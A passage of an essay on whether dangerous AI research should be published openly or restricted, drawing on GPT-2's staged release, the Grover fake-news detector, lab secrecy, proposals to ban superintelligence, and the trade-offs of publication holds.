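Defenders of openness could point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University copied the model and published their version to show how easily a malicious group could do the same. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to such tools to expose and guard against misuse. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, which writes fake news, partly to help people detect it.

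Detection worked less well than this suggests. When the Grover team used its detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. The students' argument also doesn't apply to a secret algorithm. OpenAI had described how GPT-2 worked and withheld the trained weights, so the students were repeating a known method. Their work would have been much harder if OpenAI had kept the method secret.

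The better argument for openness is that rejecting a paper can leave power over a discovery with the people who made it. They can still use what they found, and if they worked for a company, they could build the system in private, where outsiders couldn't look for its faults. Google DeepMind already holds back, for commercial reasons, papers it considers strategic, and outsiders couldn't tell that apart from a delay for safety. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are wary of publishing dangerous work, accept that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing and hold them to account.

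Scher and colleagues share the worry about power but draw the opposite conclusion. They think that, on the present course, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They would forbid everyone from building it, including those who know how. They admit that tracking chips and researchers would give governments powers they could abuse, but consider this the smaller danger. Their position is more consistent than secrecy alone, which would leave the discovery with its owners and let them keep working on it, but it requires far more trust in governments.

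Restricting publication would do some harm even if nobody abused the power to do so. Reviewers would sometimes withhold harmless work, and some of today's most useful technology came from research with no obvious application. Partnership on AI also warns of a false sense of security when a committee approves a paper but misses its main danger. A written account of the risks could serve as a "roadmap" for misuse, so Partnership on AI suggests that reviewers could require one and remove parts of it before publication. That would keep the removed parts private, but a three-month hold at arXiv would still reveal that somebody had warned about the paper.

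Some work would also move to other conferences. After the NeurIPS dispute, Chinese scientific bodies asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive, according to The Wire China. Joint work on AI between Chinese and American researchers had already peaked in 2019. A hazard rule that only one side accepted could separate the two groups further, and dangerous papers might then appear at conferences where Western safety researchers have no influence and few contacts.

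The strongest argument for restriction is that its mistakes are easier to correct. A panel that withholds a harmless algorithm can release it a year later, with the loss of a year of any benefits, but a panel that releases a dangerous one can't take the idea back. The argument is weaker when rivals are close behind, because someone less careful may make the same discovery during the delay. It also depends on someone going back to release the harmless papers, which committees tend to put off. If holds expired after six months unless renewed, the panel would have to give reasons for any further delay.
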